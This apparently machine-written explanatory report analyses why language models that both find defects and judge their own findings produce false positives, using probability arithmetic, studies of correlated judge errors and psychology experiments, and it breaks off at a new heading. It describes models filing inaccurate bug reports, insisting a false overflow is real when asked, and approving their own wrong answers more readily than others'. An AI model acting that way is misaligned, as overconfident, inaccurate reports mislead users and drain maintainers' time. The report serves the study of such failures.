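# False Positives When One AI Model Finds Defects and Judges Its Own Findings

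## What a false defect report is and how it is counted

Large language models now look for defects in code, mathematical proofs and documents, and some of the defects they report do not exist. Often the model that made the report also judges whether it is right. Suppose a developer asks a model to review a C program. The model reports a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. It cites the line that copies the data and describes how an attacker could exploit the error with an over-long message. But the model has missed a check, three functions earlier, that rejects every over-long message. When the developer asks whether it is sure about the overflow, the model says yes.

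The example is invented, but maintainers receive similar reports. IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025) mentions a false buffer-overflow report to curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, suspected that a model had written both the report and the reporter's later replies. The missed check in the example is also typical. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes false reports that often claim a check is missing without establishing whether it is implicit, happens elsewhere or is unnecessary.

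### Terms

A finding, or defect report, is a claim that a particular defect exists at a particular place. The finder searches for defects and proposes findings, and the judge decides whether each finding is real. In the example, one model does both jobs. A false positive is a finding whose defect does not exist, and a false negative is a real defect that the reviewer did not report. Precision is the share of findings that are real defects. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. The base rate is the share of examined items that are defective.

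The "particular place" in the first definition matters because a developer who trusts a report will repair the line it blames. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, show a C function in which a call to the copying routine strncpy reads beyond the memory it should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a different call and praised the faulty one as good practice. If each finding is counted separately, that answer contains two mistakes, a false positive at the line it blamed and a false negative at the line it praised.

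Many papers on verification use "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their stated requirements, and made correct code the positive class. Their "false negative" is therefore a correct program that the model rejected, and their "false positive" is a buggy program that it accepted. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) do the same with solutions to mathematical problems, which makes sense because valid solutions are rare and are what they want to keep. From here on, "positive" means that a reviewer reported a defect, and figures from works with the opposite convention have been converted to match.

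In statistics, "true positive rate" is another name for recall, but on its dashboard of vulnerabilities that Claude models find in open-source software, Anthropic uses the phrase for a kind of precision. *About this dashboard* defines it as the share of reviewed findings that outside security firms confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities Claude missed.

### Four ways a report can be wrong

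A model's defect report may cite a function or variable that appears nowhere in the program. Such a report is a false positive on almost any definition, and a text search will usually expose it. Misread code and faulty inference are more common than these inventions. Lu and colleagues found this pattern in each of ten models, none newer than 2025, when they used GPT-5 to sort 2,846 of the models' flawed explanations into twelve types of error.

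More often, the code exists but the tool reasons about it incorrectly, as with the missed length check. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of such errors. It classifies the causes of 5,896 false positives from eleven tools, seven of them built on language models, run on 24 open-source projects. In 63% of cases, the tool mistook a harmless point in the program for a dangerous one. In 15%, its analysis stopped short at the boundary of a function or file, and in 9% it overlooked a guard, a clean-up step or something similar. One detector running on GPT-4 produced nearly a third of the cases, so it strongly affects these percentages. For Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same three causes accounted for 42%, 19% and 18% of 103 false positives, so missed context and missed guards make up a larger share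 of the errors in the kind of tool that people now use. In one case similar to the invented example, Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could return early without releasing memory, but the function's caller released that memory whenever the call failed.

Studies differ in how they count a correct verdict based on wrong reasoning. Of 2,394 correct verdicts that Lu and colleagues collected, 30.3% came with a wrong explanation of the cause. A benchmark that scores only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" counts all of these as successes. Lu and colleagues instead count a vulnerable function as a false negative if the model gives the wrong cause. This lowers the model's recall, but they do not count the mistaken finding as a false positive when calculating precision, even though someone would have to read and discard it.

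In other reports, the flaw is real but unreachable, meaning that no run of the program can turn it into harm. When Li and colleagues used CodeQL, a conventional rule-based analyser, it produced 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers in the multimedia project gpac. In 4,827 of these, the code did lack a check, but the functions it called never return a null value under the project's conventions. Language models make this kind of error when they combine paths that cannot occur together. In the text editor Vim, one model traced two successive calls into two versions of a function written for different operating systems, although no single build contains both. Li and colleagues count unreachable flaws as false positives, though a maintainer who likes defensive code might still accept some of the fixes.

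Last, the flaw may be real and reachable but less serious than reported. Measured precision can depend heavily on whether such reports count as false. Of 45 vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service reported to curl, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts 5 as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, which gives a precision of 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for defects of any kind. Nie and colleagues have their judge label each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. Because their purpose is to decide whether a proof stands, the proof passes if the error is either minor or not real. They note that an error acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production software.

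A duplicate report describes a real bug but is of little use because the bug is already known. Penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the same scanning service, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). They judged one invalid and 11 genuine but already known, so 99% of the findings were real and 88% were both real and new. On its dashboard, Anthropic counts duplicates as true, along with findings that maintainers decline to fix, and puts the share of true findings at 94.2% as of November 2, 2026. The security company VulnCheck questions that figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), citing about 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and another 419 withdrawn. The figure also covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed,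 out of 37,966 candidates.

In this report, the clearest false positives are findings that cite invented code or rest on failed reasoning. Real flaws that are unreachable, overstated or already known are a separate category. Including them in a study's false positive count can change the total enough that the inclusion needs to be stated.

### Why most findings can be false

Even with the definition fixed, precision depends on the base rate of defects as well as the reviewer's skill. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 functions, 100 are defective, a base rate of 1%. A reviewer catches 90% of the defective functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, reporting one finding per flagged function.

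| Outcome | Functions | Name used here | Name where "correct" is the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, reported | 90 | true positive | true negative |
| Defective, not reported | 10 | false negative | false positive |
| Sound, reported | 495 | false positive | false negative |
| Sound, not reported | 9,405 | true negative | true positive |

The reviewer makes 585 findings and 90 of them are real, so the precision is 90/585, or 15.4%. About five findings in six are false. Nothing is badly wrong with the reviewer; sound functions simply outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, and a small error rate on a very large group outweighs a high success rate on a small one. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of sound items wrongly flagged,

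precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

To raise precision to one half at the same recall, the reviewer would have to flag only 0.9% of sound functions instead of 5%. A second check of the 585 findings would also help, to the extent that it makes mistakes on different functions than the first check did.

Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, hides the problem. This reviewer classifies 95% of the functions correctly, but a reviewer that never reported a defect would classify 99% correctly. Nie and colleagues similarly note that when valid solutions are rare, a judge can reject everything and still score well on accuracy.

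The make-up of a test set affects precision just as strongly. Jin and Chen pair every correct program with a buggy one, and Lu and colleagues test 114 vulnerable pieces of code alongside their 114 repaired versions, so the base rate in both studies is 50%. On 5,000 defective and 5,000 sound functions, the imaginary reviewer would make 4,500 true findings and 250 false ones, a precision of 94.7%. With the same error rates, its precision would be poor on an ordinary codebase, where defects are rarer. Error rates on sound and defective items carry over from a benchmark to a codebase better than precision does, provided the items are of similar difficulty.

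The people who receive the findings spend time on the false ones. In the example, they read 6.5 findings for every real defect. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes a figure of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time per report. Even at two hours each, the 495 false reports would take 990 hours.

Except in invented examples, nobody knows the true number of defects, so counts of false reports depend on someone's judgement. When Li and colleagues tested tools on known vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, they counted a warning in an affected file as false if it matched no known vulnerability, though they conceded that some of these warnings might be real discoveries. By that standard, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, together reached a precision of 32%. The 24 live projects had no list of known vulnerabilities, so the researchers had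 Codex label the warnings. It marked 103 of Claude Code's 131 warnings as false and 9 of its own 44. Codex therefore had the best result and also did the labelling. People checked 621 of the labels across all the tools and agreed with 94% of them, so it is unlikely that Codex favouring its own warnings explains the whole difference.

### One model as finder and judge

The simplest way to organise a review is to have one model search the code, write up its findings and confirm each one in a single session before a person sees it. One attraction is the price. Li and colleagues paid an average of $5.38 per project for Codex and $9.67 for Claude Code, general agents that worked without a specialised security pipeline, though they can call on helper agents. RepoAudit, a pipeline that traces paths through a program and then has a model validate each suspicious one, averaged $85.15 with a recent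 model. But a separate validation step can also be inexpensive. IRIS, which uses a conventional analyser for much of the search and then sends the results back to a model, averaged $2.02, though on a different set of projects.

A single session also keeps the context the model has built up by the time it writes up a finding, including some of the surrounding functions and project conventions. A judge in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the earlier conversation, has to read all that again or judge from an excerpt, and truncated context can cause false positives. The drawback of a single session is that it also contains the model's own argument for the finding. In the opening example, the model has just written out a detailed attack when it is asked "Are you sure?"

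There are also too few people to check findings. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic regards human validation as a bottleneck and that its scanning service sends findings to maintainers without human review. Any confirmation before maintainers receive those findings therefore has to come from a machine.

How much work an agent does before it reports a defect may matter more than whether it works alone. Codex made about 32 tool calls (such as file reads and searches) for each warning it issued, compared with 21 for Claude Code. Li and colleagues think this helps explain Codex's lower false positive rate, but the two agents run on different models, so the comparison does not establish that the extra tool calls caused the difference.

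A model that checks its own work may be judging an artifact, such as a function it has written, or a finding, which is a claim that somebody's function is defective. Self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own output, concerns the artifact. Self-verification, in which a model decides whether its output is correct, can concern either. Leniency, the tendency of a model to approve its own output, causes false negatives when the model judges its artifacts, because real defects stay hidden, and false positives when it judges its findings, because it accepts reports of defects that don't exist.

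A model that judges code strictly creates false positives by rejecting sound programs, as the models in Jin and Chen's tests frequently did, whereas strict judging of findings removes false positives along with some real defects. An experiment showing that models are lenient toward their own code is therefore evidence that they will miss bugs in it. It is evidence about false reports only if models are also lenient toward their own claims about other people's code, which needs a separate test.

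## What probability theory says about checking one's own findings

In the example of 10,000 functions, the reviewer's 585 findings include 90 real defects and 495 false positives. Suppose a judge then approves or rejects each finding. The precision of the approved findings depends on what share of the true findings and what share of the false ones the judge approves.

### The second check in odds form

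The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds that a finding is real are the number of true findings divided by the number of false ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how often the check comes out positive when the defect is real, divided by how often it comes out positive when there is none. Before any review, the odds that a function is defective are 1 to 99. The finder flags 90% of defective functions and 5% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 18, so the odds become 18 to 99, which is the same as 90 to 495.

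If the judge has the same error rates as the finder but makes its mistakes independently, its approval multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 18 again. It approves 81 of the true findings and about 25 of the false ones, which raises precision from 15% to 77%. A third check of the same kind would leave about 73 true findings and one false one.

Now suppose the finder judges its own findings and re-approves 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. On average, 85.5 true findings and 396 false ones remain. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and precision is 18%. After 585 extra judgements, a maintainer still reads 5.6 findings for every real defect, down from 6.5.

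The two judges can have the same overall error rate. If the second judge would also flag 99 of the sound functions that the finder passed, it flags 495 of all 9,900 sound functions, or 5%, the same rate as the independent judge. A test on randomly chosen functions could not reveal the difference between them. The judge's value depends on its error rate on the sound functions that the finder has wrongly flagged.

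*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) gives the general rule for a system in which a model's draft must pass a fixed, rule-based gate and then a validator. The probability that a wrong draft gets through is the product of three probabilities: that the draft is wrong, that a wrong draft passes the gate, and that the validator accepts a wrong draft that has passed the gate. This rule holds whether or not the errors are independent, whereas multiplying the overall error rates is correct only when they are.

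The 95% and 80% are invented, but model judges can be about that lenient. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues in which judges accepted 96% of valid outputs and rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones, which gives an acceptance a likelihood ratio below 1.3.

A correlation coefficient, φ, can summarise the dependence between finder and judge. If both wrongly flag a share *f* of sound functions, the judge approves a share *f* + φ(1 − *f*) of the finder's false findings. If both have recall *r*, the judge approves a share *r* + φ(1 − *r*) of the true findings. The results below use the example's error rates and assume the same φ for sound and defective functions.

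| Correlation φ | True findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 72 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 83 | 142 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 85 | 213 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 88 | 401 | 18% |

Even a small correlation between a model's errors in finding defects and its errors in judging them removes much of the benefit of the second check. A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of false findings that survive, because an independent judge would have let so few through.

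### Selection makes noise look like evidence

A finder checks many places in the code and reports the ones that seem worst, so its false findings are the sound places that look most like defects rather than a random sample of sound code.

Suppose a finder inspects 100 places that have no defects and reports the one with the strongest clue. The clues are pure noise, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of *n* such draws as (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴. This gives 2.5 standard deviations for 100 places and about 3.9 for 10,000. At any single place, a clue of 2.5 or more would turn up by chance only about once in 160 times, so it looks like good evidence to anyone who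 does not know about the other 99 places.

The effect in this model doesn't depend on the finder being biased or wanting a result. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint. In the paper's example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero and each estimate is unbiased, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

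A judge that rereads the same clue and weighs it the same way will get 2.5 again, while one that gathers new evidence with independent noise will get zero on average. Between these extremes, if the two readings have correlation ρ, the expected second reading is 2.5ρ, so a correlation of 0.8 still gives an expected reading of 2.0. This is ordinary regression toward the mean, which is weaker when the correlation is high.

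A fresh context helps only in part. It removes the finder's written argument, but the line of code that misled the finder is still there and may mislead the same model again. In one of Agarwal's campaigns, ten reviewing agents unanimously agreed that the cryptographic library OpenSSL had an exploitable flaw in how it handled malformed encrypted messages, but the flaw did not exist. Another agent, working in a fresh context, refuted the claim by compiling the library and testing it, which gave evidence that the ten reviewers had not got from reading the code.

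Selection also affects how to test a judge. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) presented a model with wrong answers to 1,929 questions. The model readily rejected the clearly wrong answers, but its verdicts depended on how plausible each answer was. False findings that experimenters make up may be easier to reject than those a finder has picked out of a large program. If so, a judge may have a lower error rate when tested on made-up findings than it would in use.

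### Asking again

If one self-check is weak, a developer might run five and keep only the findings that pass them all. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each false candidate its own probability α of passing any one check. The share of false candidates that survive *k* checks is then the average of α^*k*, which is larger than (average α)^*k* because the early checks remove the easy cases and leave the candidates this judge is most likely to accept.

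In Han's numerical example, half the candidates are wrong, the judge accepts every correct one and on average 30% of wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of the candidates that pass five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as much. After ten checks, assuming independence understates the share of wrong candidates by a factor of about 3,000, although 98% of the candidates that pass are correct.

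Some false findings may fool the judge every time, which limits how far repeated checks can raise precision. If 30% of the 495 false findings were like this, about 149 would survive any number of checks, and precision could not exceed 38% even if the judge never rejected a real defect. Real judges do reject some real defects, so extra checks can also lower precision. In another of Han's examples, the judge accepts correct candidates only 67% of the time on average. Precision peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because the later checks remove correct candidates faster than wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a condition under which taking the majority of several verdicts lowers the highest precision a system can reach.

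### What people have measured

Software engineers encountered correlated errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs.

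Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line.

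Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that testing may remove individual mistakes and leave shared ones. This would be the same kind of selection that Han describes.

A second program can still be useful despite a tenfold excess of joint failures. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that about 16,500 inputs caused at least one failure, and that only one program failed on 92% of those. Comparing its output with that of any other version would have exposed the error. (One weak program accounts for about half of all the failures, which raises that share.) They also warn that their result comes from a single problem and short programs. The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and former students disputed how far it generalises, arguing that a stricter development process can restore independence. The question has become practical again because,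 as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models make extra versions cheap.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's, both of which use multiple-choice questions. When two models on HELM both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and, in the Hugging Face data, architecture. Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others, and found that each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared wrong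 answers as correct.

The 60% cannot replace the 80% in the example because the two measure different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong, but the example requires the rate at which the judge errs when the finder has erred. Once both have accepted a false finding, their answers match automatically. Multiple-choice tests also give every model the same tempting wrong options, whereas a finder has to produce its own false findings. In the study's one other task, 20 models scored résumés against job descriptions, and their errors were correlated there too.

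Newer results on multiple-choice tests are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84% versus 91%).

Experiments on models as judges provide more relevant correlations for the running example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. A panel of *n* judges with average correlation φ carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)φ) independent judges, so these nine are equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. It also reports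 an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds, and an average of 0.24 between pairs of different models. In the running example, those values would give a precision of about 30% for the near-identical judge and 38% for a different model. These percentages are only a rough guide, since the judges were choosing the better of two answers, not assessing defects.

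Some evidence suggests much weaker dependence between strong models' errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether agents' work met written requirements. The models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means the fraction of all errors made by either model that both made, then each model repeated roughly 30% of another's mistakes, far below the 80% in the example. GPT-5.4 was also notably strict on the coding tasks, so the models' errors differed in direction too. However, the three models come from different companies, so these results may not apply to a model that judges its own findings.

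*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses 150 planted defects to compare the defects found in different sessions. The overlap was 52% between two sessions of the same model and 37% to 46% between sessions of different models. These figures measure overlap in successes, and Song does not present them as a test of correlated errors.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate that the example needs, although on a different task. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each judged its own answers in a fresh context. They accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher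 when the error was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the earlier answer did not solve the problem, because when the models answered the same questions again without seeing it, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. But the models were small, and medical images are a hard case. In a separate comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones.

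### When a stated defect is easier to check

In practice, the judge's job is narrower than the finder's, although the reasoning so far treats them as the same. A finder searches a whole program for anything that might be wrong, while a judge can focus entirely on one place and one alleged mechanism. The same model may therefore have more information when it judges than it had when it searched. Nie and colleagues built their mathematical verifier on this idea, and one of their own tests supports it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the arrangement to the work of a human referee, who first suspects a step and then checks whether the error is real and fatal. *Variation in Verification* (2025) uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the idea that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. For example, an equation may take many steps to solve,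 but a solution can be checked with one substitution.

The early experiment in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which both Nie and colleagues and the *Notes* cite in support, is less relevant than it looks. Models struggled to locate mistakes in a chain of reasoning but could correct them once told where they were. The locations came from the true answers, so every mistake the models were told about was real. They never had to conclude that an alleged mistake did not exist, which is the right conclusion for 495 of the 585 findings in the example.

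The difficulty of checking a finding depends on the claim. A buffer overflow report is a claim that some input breaks the program. A working reproducer proves it, and a guard that blocks every such input refutes it. The judge can verify either one quickly, but someone must find it first. In the report's opening example, the guard was three functions away from the cited line. A judge that read only that line would miss the guard and reach the wrong verdict. To find it, the judge would have to follow the callers, which is another search. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that, for images, a proposed answer gives the verifier a hypothesis but may leave it with the same visual problem to solve.

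*One note in three* (2026) offers some evidence on which claims are easy to check. In the study, a panel of models from two families checked alleged errors in medical notes that software had written from recorded consultations. The panel confirmed 32% of the alleged wrong doses and measurements and 25% of the alleged fabrications, but only 6% of the alleged omissions. A checker can compare a dose with the transcript, but has to judge what belonged in the note to confirm an omission. The rates also depend on how many of the allegations were true, so they do not isolate the difficulty of checking. Still, many false reports about code are also claims of omission, because they allege that the code lacks a check.

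Easier checking outweighs correlation only if the judge's likelihood ratio is high enough on the findings the finder actually made. Raising the example's precision to one half requires a ratio of 495/90, or 5.5, so a judge that approves 95% of the true findings can approve no more than 17% of the false ones.

A sufficiently accurate judge can come close to this no matter how correlated its errors are with the finder's. Suppose the judge reviewed the most plausible accusation against each of the 9,900 sound functions and wrongly accepted 99 of them (1%). Even if all 99 were among the finder's 495 false findings, the judge would reject the other 396. If it also approved 95% of the true findings, precision would be 46%, or at least 63% if it accepted only half as many false accusations. Correlation therefore lowers precision most when the judge makes about as many mistakes as the finder. If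 concentrating on one claim helps the judge make far fewer mistakes, fewer of them can overlap with the finder's.

New evidence can also help, but how much it helps has to be measured. Jin and colleagues turned accepted answers into small questions about what the image showed, and asked them in a fresh session that did not include the answers. This check overturned 24% of the wrong acceptances and 12% of the correct ones. Passing it therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.16, no better than that of the lenient self-judge in the example.

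### The missing number

Probability theory can give the precision for any set of error rates, but the rates have to be measured. In July 2026 Han knew of no work that had measured the correlation across repeated checks for a real generator and verifier. Han's proposed procedure, applied to defect reports, would take findings that the finder produced and that people or tests have refuted, and have the judge rule on each at least twice. The judge's average approval rate on these findings would replace the 80% assumed in the example. The agreement between its repeated verdicts would show whether further checks would add anything. Researchers would also need the judge's approval rate on the finder's true findings to calculate the likelihood ratio.

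Two verdicts per finding are enough to estimate the correlation, but estimating the ceiling takes many more. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per item could barely distinguish a judge that accepted the same 10% of errors every time from one that accepted them 97% of the time. The results may not apply to a new finder, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes.

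## Experiments on people who review and test

Psychologists were studying how people check their own conclusions decades before language models existed, and some of their data can be used to calculate likelihood ratios like those in the previous section. People often borrow terms from psychology when a model approves its own false finding, calling it confirmation bias or motivated reasoning. These terms describe different things and suggest different remedies.

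### Belief and desire

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief one already holds, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion one wants. A reviewer who suspects a function is faulty and then notices only the lines that fit her suspicion shows confirmation bias, even if she would be glad to be wrong. If a bounty hunter is paid for each accepted bug and stops checking once his report looks convincing, that is motivated reasoning, whether or not he started with an opinion about the code.

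Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use those most likely to produce it. But they can only reach the answer they want if they can justify it in a way that seems plausible to them.

People can favour an answer by choosing when to stop looking, even if they misread none of the evidence. In one experiment in *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992), people judged a student from information on cards that they turned over. According to Decision Science News, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student searched longer for something nice to say.

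Many false defect reports also follow a search that stopped too soon. Claude Code, for example, overlooked what a function's caller did when it falsely reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel. But a limit on time or computing, or a rule to stop when the evidence looks sufficient, would also end a search early, so a short search is weak evidence of a motive.

Unequal standards don't require a motive either. Edwards and Smith (1996) treat it as widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they examine new information, and that arguments against a belief get more scrutiny. This is partly sensible, as when someone doubts a thermometer that reads 40°C on a snowy day. It stops being sensible when the belief comes from the evidence under review. If a piece of evidence made the finder confident, a judge that examines the finding less closely because of that confidence counts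 the evidence twice.

### Looking where the hypothesis predicts a yes

In the best-known experiment on confirmation bias, participants have no reason to prefer any answer except the right one. In 1960 Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes how a typical participant guesses "increasing by 2", proposes triples such as 6, 8, 10, hears "yes" every time and becomes confident. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Every triple that increases by 2 fits that rule too, so no number of such tests could reveal the error, but testing 2, 4, 7 would have. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that later studies generally agreed with Wason that most people keep confirming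 a favourite hypothesis and fail to consider others.

Klayman and Ha accept the observation but dispute the explanation. They say participants follow a "positive test strategy", which means testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. This strategy fails in Wason's task because the guess, "increasing by 2", is narrower than the true rule. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted the guess. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have refuted the guess.

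Which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake depends on how common the target is. Let *p*(*t*) be the base rate of the target and *p*(*h*) the share of cases that the hypothesis picks out. Let *z*⁺ be the share of picked cases that turn out not to be targets, and *z*⁻ the share of unpicked cases that turn out to be targets after all. Klayman and Ha's equation can be written as

*z*⁺ = 1 − *p*(*t*)/*p*(*h*) + *z*⁻ × (1 − *p*(*h*))/*p*(*h*).

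If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as there are targets, *z*⁺ is roughly *z*⁻ × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*p*(*t*). So positive tests are more likely than negative tests to expose a mistake whenever targets make up less than half of all cases.

Defects are rare in this sense. In the example of 10,000 functions, 1% have a defect and the reviewer flags 5.85%. The reviewer is wrong about 85% of the flagged functions (495 of 585) and about 0.1% of the unflagged ones (10 of 9,415). A reviewer who double-checks only their own findings is therefore checking where mistakes are most likely.

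Which cases to re-examine also depends on which kind of error does more harm. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director who fears hiring incompetent people should examine the candidates judged competent, but for a serious communicable disease, the people to re-examine are those who tested negative. A volunteer maintainer with an inbox full of false reports resembles the personnel director, while a bank that fears one missed vulnerability is closer to the disease example.

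The positive test strategy cannot by itself explain why false findings survive a second look, because a positive test can expose a false finding if the result depends on whether the finding is true. To test the claim that a function overflows, a reviewer can run the program with an over-long message and see whether it crashes. A false finding will fail this positive test. The reviewer can instead reread the line that copies the data and confirm that it doesn't check the length. But the line would look the same if a function called earlier had already checked the length, so this test, like 6, 8, 10 in Wason's task, gives a yes under both hypotheses and has a likelihood ratio of 1.

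Ryan Tweney and colleagues greatly improved success on Wason's task by changing the feedback. They kept the rule but labelled each triple DAX (increasing) or MED (everything else) instead of answering yes or no. Klayman and Ha report that participants used even fewer negative tests than usual. But participants treated MED as a second rule to discover and looked for examples of it, which led them to the cases their first hypothesis excluded. A reviewer could similarly try to establish "this function is safe because ..." as a separate claim, with its own evidence, instead of only asking whether the reported defect is real. Experiments on models would be needed to show whether this helps a model.

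### Judging an argument without knowing it is one's own

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, studied a situation closer to that of a finder judging its own finding. They recruited 237 people online, gave them five short logic problems and asked them to justify each answer. Participants then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their answers. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's.

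Roughly half the participants did not notice. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, also measured how critical people were of an argument they knew was their own. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could revise the answer. They saw the disguised argument only after that. The table gives the results for people who did not notice the swap, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published figures.

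| What participants did | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer after justifying it (experiment 2) | 76% | 80% | 0.95 |
| Accepted their own argument as a stranger's (experiment 2) | 57% | 31% | 1.9 |
| Accepted their own argument as a stranger's (experiment 1) | 59% | 34% | 1.7 |

When people knew an answer was their own, whether they stood by it did not indicate whether it was right. Disguising the answer's source made their approval informative, but only modestly, and they also rejected many of their own good arguments. If a judge accepted 57% of the real defects and 31% of the false positives among the 585 findings of the running example, precision would rise from 15% to about 25%, but 39 of the 90 real defects would be lost.

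The disguise made participants believe both that a stranger had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues emphasize the disagreement. They argue that people examine an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion and superficially when they agree, whoever wrote it. If so, hiding the author's name would not make a judge much more careful about a finding it is already inclined to accept. Participants may also have rejected some arguments because they were reluctant to change their answer, but reluctance alone would not explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

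Another weakness is that the main results exclude everyone who reported noticing the swap. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it, by 64% to 41% in the first experiment. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* offers the sceptical reading that some of the remaining participants were just not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The published percentages may therefore overstate how readily careful reasoners would reject their own work.

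### When real cases become rare

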